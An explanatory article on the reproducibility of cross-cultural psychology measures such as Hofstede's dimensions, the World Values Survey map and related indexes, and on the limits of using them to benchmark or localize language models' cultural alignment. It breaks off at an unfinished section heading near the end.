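# How well cross-cultural psychology findings replicate, and whether AI alignment can rely on them

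## What cross-cultural psychology measures and what AI developers want from it

Cross-cultural psychology compares populations, usually whole countries, to find out which features of human thought, values and behavior vary between them. Researchers mainly either repeat an experiment in several societies to see whether the result changes, or give the same questionnaire to people in many countries and compare the average answers. Managers and consultants have long used those averages to plan work abroad. More recently, AI researchers have used them to judge whose values a language model's answers resemble (a language model is the kind of program behind ChatGPT), and as a possible guide to how the model should behave in different parts of the world.

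"Cultures differ" can mean at least three things here. It can mean that an experimental effect differs between populations, as when a visual illusion is stronger in one society than in another. It can mean that countries differ in their average values, as when people in one country rate God as more important, on average, than people in another do. Or it can mean that such differences fall along a few dimensions, so that a country's scores on a handful of scales, such as individualism versus collectivism, roughly predict how its people will answer many other questions. Writers often conflate these claims and use evidence for one to support another.

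### Hofstede, WEIRD samples and moral foundations

The best-known country scores come from Geert Hofstede (1928–2020), a Dutch psychologist. He analyzed more than 100,000 questionnaires that IBM had collected from its employees in 40 countries between 1967 and 1972. In *National Cultures, Organizational Cultures, and the Role of Management*, Hofstede (2011) recalled that he first struggled for a long time to find patterns across individual employees, and that the data made much more sense once he compared the mean answers of countries. His central claim, published in 1980, was that national cultures differ along a small number of dimensions and that every country can be scored on each one. The current model has six dimensions, with scores from 0 to 100 for 76 to 93 countries, depending on the dimension.

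| Dimension | What a high score stands for | What Hofstede found it goes with |
|---|---|---|
| Power distance | Less powerful people accept and expect that power is unequal | Income inequality, violence in national politics |
| Individualism (against collectivism) | People look after themselves and their immediate families | National wealth, faster walking |
| Masculinity (against femininity) | A preference for achievement, assertiveness and material success | Fewer women in parliament |
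| Uncertainty avoidance | Discomfort with unclear or unknown situations | More laws and rules, faster driving |
| Long-term orientation | Thrift and education as preparation for the future | Higher savings rates |
| Indulgence (against restraint) | Freedom to enjoy life and follow one's impulses | More obesity, smaller police forces |

Later researchers had better samples, such as those of the World Values Survey, which began in the early 1980s and interviews nationally representative samples in waves about five years apart. Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel used some of its questions to place countries on a map with two axes. The Institute for Futures Studies' *World Values Survey* page describes one axis as running from bare survival to quality of life, trust and self-realization, and the other from religion and respect for authority to secular, rational values. The survey's organizers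 say that each new wave has reproduced both axes and that countries' relative positions are "astoundingly stable", even though populations become more secular and self-expressive as they grow richer and better educated. Hofstede saw no problem with one researcher finding six dimensions and others two. He compared the social world to a cake that can be cut in different ways, and said no set of dimensions was the correct one.

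*The weirdest people in the world?* (Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan, 2010) cited an analysis of leading psychology journals from 2003 to 2007, in which 96 percent of subjects came from Western industrialized countries, home to 12 percent of the world's population. The United States alone supplied 68 percent. Henrich and colleagues called these populations WEIRD, for Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic. Such narrow samples would do little harm if people everywhere responded alike, or if WEIRD people were near the middle of the human range. But after reviewing comparative research on visual perception, fairness, cooperation and spatial reasoning, among other topics, they concluded that results vary substantially and that WEIRD subjects are often outliers. They still expected a full count of human similarities to be large, but complained that psychologists could not tell universal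 findings from local ones with the samples they had.

Moral foundations theory starts from what moralities have in common. Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph set it out in 2004, drawing on the work of Richard Shweder, among others. Shweder's research in Bhubaneswar, India, had led him to argue that Western psychologists were studying only the part of morality concerned with harm, rights and justice. *Moral Foundations Theory* (Graham, Haidt and colleagues, 2013) compares morality to taste. All human tongues have the same five receptors, but cuisines differ enormously. The five moral counterparts are care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. On this account, evolution supplies a "first draft" of the moral mind, and each culture edits it. Graham and colleagues doubted that their list would survive unchanged, and in 2023 the theory's developers split fairness into equality and proportionality.

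### How the three claims come apart

Each of the claims can be true even if the others are false. Henrich and colleagues made one of these distinctions when they left value surveys, including Hofstede's and Inglehart's, out of their review because researchers already expect personal values to vary. They looked only at effects that psychologists had mostly assumed to be universal. So if an experiment on fairness finds that Americans are unusual, that doesn't support any country's individualism score, and the finding would still hold if the individualism scale proved invalid.

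Surveys can also agree on countries' average values without agreeing on their scores on a dimension. For *Measuring Cultural Dimensions*, Gerlach and Eriksson (2021) surveyed 22,863 people in 57 countries, mostly students, using three scales from Hofstede's current questionnaire, the Values Survey Module 2013 (VSM 2013). To check their samples, they also compared how much people in each country valued autonomy with results from the World Values Survey. The two sets of country averages correlated at 0.65 across 46 countries, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. Individualism scores from the same samples correlated at only 0.23 with Hofstede's published scores. Two independent surveys therefore found similar differences in values between countries, but a scale built for one of Hofstede's main dimensions did not reproduce the expected pattern. This is stronger evidence against the questionnaire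 than against individualism as a dimension, and Gerlach and Eriksson also blamed the questionnaire.

The claim about dimensions requires some differences between countries, but they may be tiny. For example, country averages could line up neatly along a single dimension between 49 and 51, while people within each country range from 0 to 100.

### Reliability, validity and levels

Psychologists first judge a scale by its reliability, meaning how closely repeated or parallel measurements agree. For example, Gerlach and Eriksson cite correlations of 0.61 to 0.75 between repeated measurements with early versions of Hofstede's questionnaire.

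Cronbach's alpha is a reliability figure that needs only one round of data. It captures how far the items of a scale vary together, on the reasoning that several questions about the same thing ought to rise and fall together. For *k* standardized items with an average correlation of *r* between them,

alpha = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

The usual minimum for alpha is about 0.70. A four-item scale reaches this when its items correlate at about 0.37 on average. Alpha is zero if the items are unrelated and negative if they correlate negatively on average. Hofstede's original three-item power distance scale had an alpha of 0.84. His scales are meant for comparing countries, so the relevant correlations are between the items' national averages.

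A scale is valid if it measures what its makers say it measures. One of the VSM 2013 items for power distance is about how important it is to have a boss you can respect. Gerlach and Eriksson found almost no relation between countries' answers to it and their existing power distance scores (a correlation of −0.10), which is a reason to doubt that the item measures power distance. In classical test theory, a scale has to be reliable to be valid, but a reliable scale can still be invalid, just as a bathroom scale that always adds three kilos is consistent but wrong. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (Nguyen and Ahmad, 2026) applies this rule to language models.

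A replication tests an earlier finding again with independent data. For example, Gerlach and Eriksson tried to recover Hofstede's country scores using data from people who had never worked for IBM.

Finally, a pattern may hold at the country level, between national averages, without holding at the individual level, between persons. Suppose that countries where people care a lot about free time are also countries where people care a lot about interesting work. Within each country, the people who care most about free time may still care least about interesting work. Hofstede held that dimensions for comparing countries are completely different from dimensions for comparing individuals, and warned that applied fields tend to confuse them.

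### How a language model comes by its answers

A language model produces text one small piece at a time by estimating which piece is likely to come next. Developers first train it on an enormous quantity of text, adjusting millions or billions of internal numbers to improve the estimates. Attitudes that are common in the text affect those estimates. The text is mostly English-language writing from the internet, and *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) lists cultural assumptions, political orientations and social norms among what a model learns from it.

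Developers then refine the model for particular purposes, such as by training it on sample answers or rewarding answers that people rate highly. This stage is called post-training. *AI Safety Report 2026*, a heise online news article on an international scientific assessment, describes it as an increasing focus of efforts to improve AI. Companies can also use post-training to teach a model their own rules. OpenAI, for example, trains its models to follow a public document that describes how it wants them to behave.

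After that the model is finished, and whatever people type into it is a prompt. A prompt changes the model's answer but not the model itself. A company can place standing instructions ahead of every conversation, and a researcher can tell the model to answer as a person from Egypt or Japan would, a technique called cultural prompting. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, call prompting the most common way to steer models toward a cultural perspective.

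### Scoring a model against a country

Khan and colleagues define a model's cultural alignment as the degree to which its behavior reflects common beliefs within a culture about what is desirable and proper. To measure it, researchers usually give the model survey questions that people in many countries have already answered, make it choose among the same fixed options, score its choices as they would a human sample's, and calculate how far the result lies from each country's. In *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023) did this with five OpenAI models and nationally representative survey data. They found that all five models' answers were close to those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries, and then tried cultural prompting as a remedy.

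Others use Hofstede's cultural dimensions. *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026) describes a benchmark of requests for advice that covers five of these dimensions, and a study that gave several models his questionnaire, the VSM 2013. Convenience must be part of the reason, since researchers can download the country scores from Geert Hofstede's *Dimension data matrix* (2015) and use them without asking permission.

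A benchmark of this kind uses the human data as its answer key, so the data must be accurate. If a country's published individualism score is badly off, a model that answers exactly as the country's people do will look misaligned, and one that reproduces the error will look good. The scores have to be reliable, valid and reasonably recent. The questionnaire also has to relate to the underlying trait in the same way in every country compared, a condition psychologists call measurement invariance. How much of the psychology has to be right depends on the benchmark's design. A researcher who compares a model's answers with a country's answers, question by question, relies only on the claim that average values differ between countries, while one who reports that a model is "individualist" also needs the psychological dimensions to be valid. The experiments behind the WEIRD critique supply no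 country scores for either purpose, but they are relevant to a developer who assumes that findings from American students hold for users everywhere.

Geert Hofstede's *The 6D model of national culture* cautions that the numbers "do not really 'mean' anything" and are there for convenience, while the worldwide pattern is what matters. This caution fits poorly with benchmarks that measure a model's distance from a single country, because they rely on those numbers.

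### Setting a model's behavior by region

The other use is to adapt a model's behavior to where its users are. OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) says that a locally relevant system should speak local languages, respect local laws and reflect "cultural norms and values". The company is piloting a version of ChatGPT for students in Estonia, with local curricula and teaching approaches. Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), localization in the company's own consumer products may never override principles ranked above the "guideline" level, except to comply with the law. OpenAI adds that localization may affect language or tone but not the substance or balance of the facts. Developers can look up curricula and laws, but norms and values are harder to identify, and national averages are the obvious source to turn to.

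A regional setting has the same requirements as a benchmark, and the country average must also be informative about individual users. A benchmark's country score can be a correct average even if it describes no particular person. But when a student in Tallinn opens ChatGPT, a regional setting treats that student as typical of Estonia.

*Fashion Founded on a Flaw* (2013) quotes Hofstede as attributing only 4.2 percent of the total variance in his own data to nationality. By a rough calculation that assumes bell-shaped distributions, a random person from a country one standard deviation above the average country would outscore a random person from a country one standard deviation below it about 62 times in 100, compared with 50 if nationality made no difference.

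More recent data show a similar pattern. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (Yao, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) used a questionnaire to measure the values of more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. Demographic groups within a culture (by age, gender, region or ethnicity) differed by 0.306 on average, compared with 0.354 between cultures. All four societies are Asian and three share a Confucian history, so a wider range of countries might well show larger gaps between cultures.

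Yao and colleagues also asked participants to rank the values that mattered in concrete situations, and checked whether each person's questionnaire profile predicted the order. It did about 53 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The method may explain some of this weak result, because a language model had to translate the values people named into the questionnaire's categories. Still, participants' priorities shifted with the subject. They gave conformity more weight than self-direction on questions of law, rights and social justice (0.201 against 0.153), but gave self-direction far more weight than conformity on choices about their own lives (0.361 against 0.115). A developer who set a single national level of conformity would get one of these subjects wrong, even for a user who matched the national average exactly.

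## How Hofstede's country scores are made and whether they reproduce

Most of the country scores that developers can download under Hofstede's name come from two rounds of IBM staff surveys, in 1967–69 and 1971–73. In *Replicating and Extending Cross-National Value Studies* (2013), Hofstede explained that he had compared people in the same seven occupational categories across the company's national subsidiaries. This kept employer and type of work roughly constant while nationality varied.

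Some of the national samples were small. A country qualified for the 1980 book if at least four of the seven categories had eight or more respondents, so 32 people could be enough. *New developments in Hofstede's Individualism-Collectivism* (Komisarof and Akaliyski, 2025) reports that Hofstede relaxed this rule in 2001 and added ten countries with 56 to 132 respondents each. The scores for the Arabic-speaking region come from 141 people in seven countries. Many other countries never took part in the IBM surveys, and their scores come from later studies or from experts' "informed estimates".

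IBM had not written its survey questions to compare national values, so Hofstede had to pick out usable ones afterwards. To measure individualism, he used six things a person might want from a job. Wanting time for one's personal life, freedom to choose one's own approach, and challenging work counted toward individualism, while wanting training, good physical working conditions, and full use of one's skills counted toward collectivism. Komisarof and Akaliyski object that these questions hardly address how tightly people are bound to their groups, which is how Hofstede defined the dimension.

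Michael Harris Bond's team found long-term orientation with a questionnaire that Chinese academics had helped to design, and Michael Minkov, later a co-author of Hofstede's, proposed indulgence. The scores for both dimensions on Hofstede's website come from World Values Survey interviews held between 2005 and 2009. A country's six-score profile can therefore combine four scores from office workers around 1970 with two from representative national samples taken more than 30 years later.

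### The formulas

Hofstede published the first Values Survey Module in 1980 so that other researchers could repeat the comparison. The 2013 version has 24 questions on values, four for each dimension, and each question has five answer options. In the job questions, 1 means "of utmost importance" and 5 means "of very little or no importance".

A researcher averages the answers to each question within each country and enters the averages in a formula. *m*₄, for example, is a country's mean answer to question 4. *Calibrated to Whom?* (2026), a paper on language models, reproduces all six formulas, including these two:

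Individualism = 35(*m*₄ − *m*₁) + 35(*m*₉ − *m*₆) + *C*

Power distance = 35(*m*₇ − *m*₂) + 25(*m*₂₀ − *m*₂₃) + *C*

| Question | What it is about | What raises the country's score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Time for personal or home life | Individualism: people find it more important |
| 4 | Job security | Individualism: people find it less important |
| 6 | Interesting work | Individualism: people find it more important |
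| 9 | A job that family and friends respect | Individualism: people find it less important |
| 2 | A boss one can respect | Power distance: people find it more important |
| 7 | A boss who consults one on decisions | Power distance: people find it less important |
| 20 | Subordinates afraid to contradict the boss | Power distance: people see it more often |
| 23 | Avoiding structures with two bosses | Power distance: people agree more |

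If a hypothetical country had mean answers of 1.70 on question 1, 2.10 on question 4, 1.60 on question 6 and 2.50 on question 9, its individualism score would be 35 × (2.10 − 1.70) + 35 × (2.50 − 1.60) + *C*, or 45.5 + *C*. If job security mattered slightly less to people there, and the mean on question 4 were 2.30 instead, the score would rise by 7 points to 52.5 + *C*. In a sample of 50 people, that would happen if ten of them each chose the next higher-numbered option on question 4.

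Chance alone can shift a score by that much. If answers have a standard deviation of about 1, the mean of 50 answers has a standard error of 0.14, or about 5 points after multiplying by the question's weight of 35. Combining four such questions with unrelated errors gives a standard error of about 10 points. The individualism index normally spans about 100 points between the most collectivist and the most individualist countries, so a sample of this size is enough to tell the extremes apart but not to reliably rank countries with similar scores.

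*C* is a constant that the researcher chooses, usually to bring all the scores between 0 and 100. It is the same for every country in a study, so it doesn't affect the differences between countries' scores. But a single score has no meaning by itself, because it depends on the choice of *C*. The invented country scores 35.5 with a *C* of −10 and 65.5 with a *C* of 20.

Errors in copying the formulas' weights can also change the scores. *CulFiT* (2025), a paper on training language models with cultural data, prints a weight of 25 in the masculinity formula where the original has 35. With the misprinted weight, a difference of 0.2 on the questions it applies to would count for 5 points instead of 7.

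### Why new scores cannot be set beside the published ones

Hofstede and Minkov wrote a manual for the questionnaire, which a blog has reposted under the title *Working Paper* (2019). They insist that samples from different countries match on everything besides nationality that could affect the answers, such as gender, age, education, occupation and the time of the survey. They call 50 respondents per country ideal if the group is homogeneous, and advise against using fewer than 20. Translation could also cause differences between countries' scores. The download page, *VSM 2013*, offers volunteers' translations "without quality control".

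The manual also rules out comparing new results with the scores in Hofstede's books, because a new sample would have to match IBM's employees of around 1970, and the date alone makes that practically impossible. To add a new country, researchers have to survey it together with at least one of the original countries, using the same kind of respondents in both, and then anchor the new scores to the published ones. For example, if American students scored 70 and the published American score was 91, the researchers would add 21 points to the score of every country in their study.

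Oliver Fischer and Ahmad Al-Issa gave an Arabic version of Hofstede's 1994 questionnaire to 329 University of Sharjah students from seven Arab societies. They compared the results with the IBM scores for the Arabic-speaking region and were surprised that the two differed. Hofstede replied that the two sets of scores were not comparable, and that only similar scores would have been surprising. He thought the differences among the seven student groups were more or less valid.

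Hofstede wrote that new samples can't be expected to reproduce his published scores, but that they "usually do replicate the differences between country scores". Anyone with data from enough countries can test that claim. Adding the same constant to every country's new score doesn't change how the new scores correlate with the old ones, so no choice of constant can fix a questionnaire whose results correlate poorly with them.

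### Tests with new data

Gerlach and Eriksson tested three of the six scales in a 57-country survey. They calculated Cronbach's alpha from national averages, as the manual requires, and compared their country scores with those on the Hofstede Insights website at the time.

| Scale | Alpha, everyone | Alpha, female students aged 18 to 28 | Correlation with official scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individualism | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.23 (51 countries) |
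| Power distance | −0.71 | −0.34 | 0.17 (51 countries) |
| Indulgence | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.28 (48 countries) |

In the full sample, no alpha came near the usual minimum of 0.70. The alphas imply an average correlation of about 0.01 among the four individualism questions and about 0.10 among the four indulgence questions. For power distance the average was about −0.12, so a country that scored high on one question was, if anything, slightly more likely to score low on another. The correlations with the official scores were so weak that all three confidence intervals included zero.

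The low alphas could have come from poorly matched samples, so Gerlach and Eriksson repeated the calculation with 8,620 young female students, a group about as uniform as Hofstede's method could require. The alphas were still far below the minimum. The samples also captured at least some national differences, since their average autonomy scores had matched those of the World Values Survey well.

That check doesn't rule out the possibility that inexperience with work made the students' answers less reliable. All eight questions for individualism and power distance are about jobs and bosses, which many of the students may never have had, while autonomy has little to do with work. But the indulgence scale did badly too, and its questions are about fun, moderation, happiness and being free to do what one wants, which students know as much about as anyone.

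Individual questions whose wording stayed close to the original reproduced part of the original pattern, which suggests that the revisions damaged the questionnaire. Of the four questions for power distance, only the one about having two bosses resembles a question from the IBM survey. It correlated at 0.54 with the official scores, while the other three ranged from −0.11 to 0.14. Of the questions for indulgence, the one on happiness was closest to the World Values Survey questions behind the official scores, and it had the highest correlation, at 0.40.

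Before 2013, Paul Spector, Cary Cooper and Kate Sparks had already tested the 1994 version in 23 countries and found generally poor alphas, some of them negative. According to Gerlach and Eriksson's account of the dispute, Hofstede replied that the country scores were well established as valid, so the scales had to be reliable too. He also suspected that the samples were badly matched. Spector and Cooper then controlled for the respondents' demographics, but the alphas didn't improve.

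Hofstede's logic is sound within limits, but most of the evidence for validity concerned scores from the IBM questions, so it doesn't show that a questionnaire with different questions is valid. Hofstede and Minkov conceded in the manual that they could not prove the reliability of the new scores in advance.

Vas Taras, Piers Steel and Bradley Kirkman found more support for the model in 2012. They combined many replications in a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of separate studies, and found that the replications matched Hofstede's original pattern of country scores fairly well, though later ones matched it less well. Many of these studies used questionnaires other than the VSM. Real cultural change or changes in the questionnaires could explain the decline.

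Gerlach and Eriksson also compared their results with the meta-analysis's scores for 2000–2010. The correlation for individualism rose from 0.23 to 0.41, which is consistent with the older scores being out of date. For power distance, it stayed low, at 0.14. They also mention that publication bias may have made it harder for researchers to publish results that looked nothing like Hofstede's, which would make replications look more successful in the meta-analysis than they were overall.

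Masculinity and uncertainty avoidance have reproduced worst. Minkov and Anneli Kaasa followed Hofstede's own approach across 47 countries and could not reproduce either. Minkov had already concluded from a separate international survey that neither dimension was internally consistent. He also found no equivalent of them in the World Values Survey, and recommended dropping both. He had worked closely with Hofstede, so hostility toward the whole approach can't explain his recommendation. He merged power distance with individualism because the two are statistically indistinguishable in country data. Hofstede knew they correlated closely but kept them separate on conceptual grounds.

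### McSweeney's critique and Hofstede's answer

Brendan McSweeney, a British management scholar, went further than any of these. In the title of a 2002 article about how Hofstede had used the IBM data, he called Hofstede's model "a triumph of faith" and "a failure of analysis". Hofstede replied in *Dimensions do not exist* (2002), sorting McSweeney's points into objections he had heard before: that surveys are the wrong way to measure culture, that employees of one company can't represent a nation, and that the data were out of date.

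Hofstede agreed that surveys should not be the only method. He answered the objection that his samples were unrepresentative by saying that he had measured differences between nations, which equivalent samples can reveal even if none of them is typical of its country. He answered the objection that his data were old by saying that he had kept only data that remained stable between the two IBM survey rounds, and that he assumed the dimensions had centuries-old roots.

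Hofstede's main complaint was that McSweeney had ignored the validation, which fills most of the 1980 book. While teaching at a business school in Lausanne in the early 1970s, Hofstede had given some of the IBM questions to 362 managers from about 30 countries. They worked for other organizations and all answered in English, yet the major differences between countries reappeared. By 2001 he had counted more than 400 significant correlations between his scores and outside data, including national wealth and other people's surveys.

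The Lausanne result is good evidence that the large differences did not come from IBM's company culture or from translation, but its average of about 12 managers per country is too small to confirm individual country scores. Hofstede's argument about equivalent samples also has a weakness. Komisarof and Akaliyski point out that a middle-class person in France is close to the national average, while the Indian middle class is roughly the richest 5 percent. An IBM engineer in Paris and one in Delhi can therefore have the same occupation but very different social positions, which could explain some of the difference between their answers.

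The 400 correlations are harder to judge, because a list of successes doesn't show how many predictions failed. McSweeney, Brown and Iliopoulou (2010), in *How Not to Do Cross Cultural Analysis*, tested one that Hofstede had repeated in several books. He wrote that "masculine" countries such as Ireland, Britain and the United States fight out their industrial conflicts, while "feminine" Sweden, Denmark and the Netherlands prefer to compromise. McSweeney and his colleagues looked up the working days lost to strikes and lockouts per 1,000 employees between 1996 and 2005. Denmark lost the most of the six in both 1996–2000 and 2001–2005. The three masculine countries held the top three places in only one of the ten years.

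A wider comparison covered eight masculine and eight feminine countries. Japan was the most masculine of the 16, so it should have had the most disputes, but no country had fewer. This is a single prediction from what may be the weakest of the dimensions, and days lost to strikes are only one sign of how a country handles conflict, but Hofstede had chosen the example himself.

Hofstede told his students that dimensions don't exist. He said they are constructs, justified only if they help explain and predict behavior, and that "the moment they stop doing that we should be prepared to drop them".

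### The new individualism scores of 2023

In 2015, Hofstede Insights, a consultancy that sold training based on Hofstede's work, surveyed more than 55,000 people in 56 countries with funding from the advertising company MediaCom. The samples closely matched national populations on basic demographics. Minkov and Hofstede began using these data to revise the model, but they disagreed about how much to change, and Minkov continued without Hofstede.

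Minkov's individualism scale has seven questions, each with an individualist answer, a collectivist answer and one in between. For example, people count as more individualist if they would let others break useless rules, would argue with people of their own rank, rarely observe religious rules, or hate to be a boss. The scale produced scores for 55 countries. Minkov and Kaasa later added 47 more countries from the World Values Survey, using three questions on whether homosexuality, abortion and divorce can be justified.

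On October 16, 2023, the consultancy, now called The Culture Factor, put the new individualism scores on its website. The United States fell from 91 to 60, while Japan rose from 46 to 62, slightly above the United States. China's old score was 20, far toward the collectivist end, but the new scores move East Asian societies in general toward the midpoint or past it, some of them close to the new American score. Northwestern Europe is now the most individualist region, and African, Middle Eastern and South Asian countries are the most collectivist. Komisarof and Akaliyski describe the result as a North–South dimension rather than the East–West one many people imagine.

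The old and new individualism scores correlate at 0.75 across 58 countries. This is probably the best recent evidence for Hofstede's model, or at least for its individualism dimension, because Minkov used different questions and different kinds of respondents more than 40 years later and still got a similar ordering of countries. But a correlation of 0.75 still allows large differences for individual countries, including the United States and Japan, which AI researchers particularly like to compare. Americans would be expected to score 45 points higher on individualism than the Japanese in a benchmark based on the old scores, but almost the same in one based on the new scores.

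The 31-point drop in the American individualism score may partly reflect a change in Americans, but the sample and the questions also changed, and nobody can say how much of the drop is due to each. The Culture Factor's *Frequently asked questions* suggests that rising inequality may have lowered the score, but also that the old score may have been too high because IBM's American respondents were mostly white. The definition is different too, because Minkov treats a high regard for power and status as part of collectivism, which Hofstede did not.

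The new scores do remove some oddities. In the old ranking, India was more individualist than Greece or Argentina, and Hungary came second in Europe, after Britain. India and Hungary are now near countries with a similar history and level of development. The new scores also correlate more strongly than Hofstede's with the rule of law and political freedom, which both men expected to go with individualism.

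Other features are hard to defend. The scale counts arriving exactly on time as individualist, on the theory that punctual people respect the interests of strangers, but Minkov and his co-authors admitted that this part was "not strongly convincing". Mixing two data sources also causes trouble, since the Netherlands comes first in the 2015 survey but Sweden would come first if the scale used World Values Survey questions throughout.

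Even Komisarof and Akaliyski disagree about Japan. Komisarof, an American who has lived there for 27 years, finds it clearly more collectivist than the United States, and notes that Japanese people can be intensely loyal to companies and student clubs. Akaliyski, who has worked with Minkov on the revision, finds Japan far more individualist than its reputation suggests. Japan's high individualism score makes sense if collectivism means loyalty to one's extended family, ethnic group or religion, but less sense if it also includes loyalty to one's workplace. Several other international indexes also put Japan close to the United States, and even in Hofstede's old individualism ranking Japan was slightly above the middle.

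### Three versions under one name

The change of 2023 left at least three versions of the model in circulation. Komisarof and Akaliyski compare them dimension by dimension:

| Hofstede's website | The Culture Factor's website | Revised Minkov-Hofstede model |
|---|---|---|
| Individualism, original scores | Individualism, Minkov and Kaasa's scores | Individualism, redefined |
| Power distance | Same scores | Merged with individualism |
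| Uncertainty avoidance | Same scores | Dropped |
| Masculinity | Same scores, renamed Motivation Toward Achievement and Success | Dropped |
| Long-term orientation | Same name, but Minkov and Kaasa's scores for a different scale | Replaced by monumentalism-flexibility |
| Indulgence | Same scores | Left out |

Monumentalism-flexibility contrasts cultures that prize pride and a consistent self with those that prize adaptability and self-improvement. Hofstede's son Gert Jan, who runs his father's website, wants the revised model dissociated from the family name. The Culture Factor no longer has the right to use the name, but it still publishes scores for four dimensions that Minkov no longer treats as separate, alongside two sets of scores that Hofstede never accepted.

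Knowing which website a researcher used isn't enough to tell which scores they used. Geert Hofstede's data page offers two files because some scores from replications fell outside the range of 0 to 100. The second file adjusts those scores to fit the range, for example by cutting Slovakia's masculinity score from 110 to 100. The Culture Factor also displayed an older set of scores during the first week of March 2025 because of a technical error. The company's guidance on interpreting the scores is mixed. It calls countries above 50 individualist and those below 50 collectivist, but also says that a score is meaningless without a comparison.

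AI researchers still use the older numbers. *Cultural Value Differences of LLMs* (2024) lists individualism scores of 91 for the United States, 46 for Japan and 20 for China as its human results. *Calibrated to Whom?* (2026) also gives the United States 91, but it compares the American profile with two published profiles of Saudi Arabia, Hofstede's and one by Almutairi and colleagues from 2021. In Hofstede's profile, Saudi Arabia is 66 points less individualist than the United States and 16 points less indulgent. In the 2021 profile, it is 43 points less individualist and 54 points less indulgent.

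## Country indexes built from representative value surveys

Hofstede had to draw conclusions about nations from the staff of one company, IBM. The World Values Survey and its sister project, the European Values Study, question random samples of whole adult populations, and researchers have built several country indexes from the answers. These indexes are better evidence than the IBM scores that countries differ in a consistent way.

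### How the Inglehart-Welzel map is computed

The map uses ten survey items. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026) assigns five to each axis, as is usual.

| Survival to self-expression: a country scores higher if people | Traditional to secular: a country scores higher if people |
|---|---|
| say they are happy | find God less important in their lives |
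| say most people can be trusted | find abortion more justifiable |
| have signed a petition, or might | are less proud of their nationality |
| find homosexuality more justifiable | are less keen on greater respect for authority |
| put free speech and a say in politics before order and stable prices | want children to learn independence and determination rather than obedience and faith |

Tao and colleagues rebuilt the map to place OpenAI's models on it, following the survey organizers' instructions. They standardized each answer, so that a question with ten options has the same spread as one with three. Principal component analysis then finds the weighted sum of the ten answers that varies most from person to person, and a second sum that captures as much as possible of the remaining variation. A rotation turns the two sums so that each item counts mainly toward one of them. Fixed formulas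 convert the results to the published axes:

Survival to self-expression = 1.81 × (first component) + 0.38

Traditional to secular = 1.61 × (second component) − 0.01

A country's position is the average of its people's scores. If a country averaged 0.5 on the first component and −0.4 on the second, its rescaled position would be 1.29 on the horizontal axis and −0.65 on the vertical axis. Like the constant in Hofstede's formulas, the rescaling doesn't change the order of countries. But it stretches the horizontal axis slightly more than the vertical one, which affects distances measured on the map.

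The two components capture 39 percent of the variation between persons. Inglehart's older procedure analyzed country averages instead. *Cultures as networks of cultural traits* (2020) repeated it with 54 countries, and two components captured 71 percent of the variation between countries. Averaging cancels out most of the differences between people in the same country, so the map summarizes countries much better than it summarizes people.

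Tao and colleagues had to leave out Egypt, Kuwait, Qatar, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan because each lacked valid answers to at least one of the ten questions. Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, found that missing answers were concentrated on politically and morally sensitive questions in authoritarian, religious and post-conflict societies.

### Where countries sit and how far they have moved

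The horizontal axis, from survival to self-expression, concerns how free people are from kinship obligations in planning their lives, according to the World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023). This freedom sounds much like individualism.

Rich countries tend toward the upper right of the map, where values are more secular and self-expressive, and poor countries tend toward the lower left. Inglehart and Welzel (2005), in *Exploring the Unknown*, found that some countries depart from this pattern because of their history. Communist rule left societies more secular and more concerned with survival than their wealth would predict. English-speaking countries, especially the United States, are more traditional than their wealth would predict.

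Inglehart and Welzel used these regularities to predict the positions of 64 countries in the surveys of 1999–2001. Their model used national income five years earlier, the share of workers in industry or services, years of communist rule, and a constant for each cultural zone, such as Protestant Europe. On average, a country's predicted and actual positions fell within a circle covering less than 2 percent of the map. For countries surveyed before, this partly confirms that their positions are stable, since their own earlier answers had helped set the zone constants. The twelve countries that had never taken part were a fairer test.

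Countries do move on the map over time, though. Daryani and colleagues followed 40 countries through three or four surveys each between about 1999 and 2023. Only Russia, Colombia, the Philippines and Cyprus counted as stable, meaning that they moved less per decade than about a third of the average country's distance from the map's center. Ten countries moved in a fairly constant direction, while India, Indonesia, Japan, Jordan, South Korea and Zimbabwe doubled back. The other 20, including the United States and China, did not clearly fit either pattern.

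This is compatible with the stable relative positions that the survey's organizers report, because nearly every country moved in the same direction, toward more secular and self-expressive values. An old position may still rank a country correctly but no longer reflect what its people think. Tao and colleagues averaged all of each country's surveys from 2005 to 2022, so a country that moved steadily over that period is shown at an earlier position than its current one.

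### Schwartz, GLOBE, and Beugelsdijk and Welzel

Shalom Schwartz, an Israeli psychologist, started from a theory of basic human values. *Country's value priorities in health crisis* describes the version of his questionnaire that the European Social Survey uses. People respond on a six-point scale to 21 short statements about personal values, and researchers average the results by country. Schwartz's own worldwide country scores come mostly from teachers and students. One of his dimensions, autonomy versus embeddedness, is about whether a society treats people as independent or as parts of a group.

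GLOBE, a project led by the management scholar Robert House, surveyed middle managers in about 60 societies and published its main results in 2004. Its questions on collectivism include whether people in a society prefer individual or team sports and how much they value group cohesion.

Beugelsdijk and Welzel (2018), in *Dimensions and Dynamics of National Culture*, tried to rebuild Hofstede's model from the World Values Survey and the European Values Study. They searched 237 attitude questions for those whose country averages correlated at 0.5 or more with one of his four original dimensions. After discarding questions with poor coverage and adding five that Hofstede had used for his two later dimensions, they had 15. Across 63 countries, these formed three dimensions rather than six: Collectivism–Individualism, Duty–Joy and Distrust–Trust. The final scales had alphas of 0.87, 0.77 and 0.75,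 all above the usual minimum.

Beugelsdijk and Welzel chose questions for their agreement with Hofstede's scores, so their own scores can't independently confirm his. The loss of half the dimensions is more informative, because choosing questions this way favored his results. They also measured change in countries with surveys at least 15 years apart. On scales from 0 to 100, the average country moved 4 points toward individualism, 11 toward joy and 10 toward distrust.

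### The individualism index of 2025

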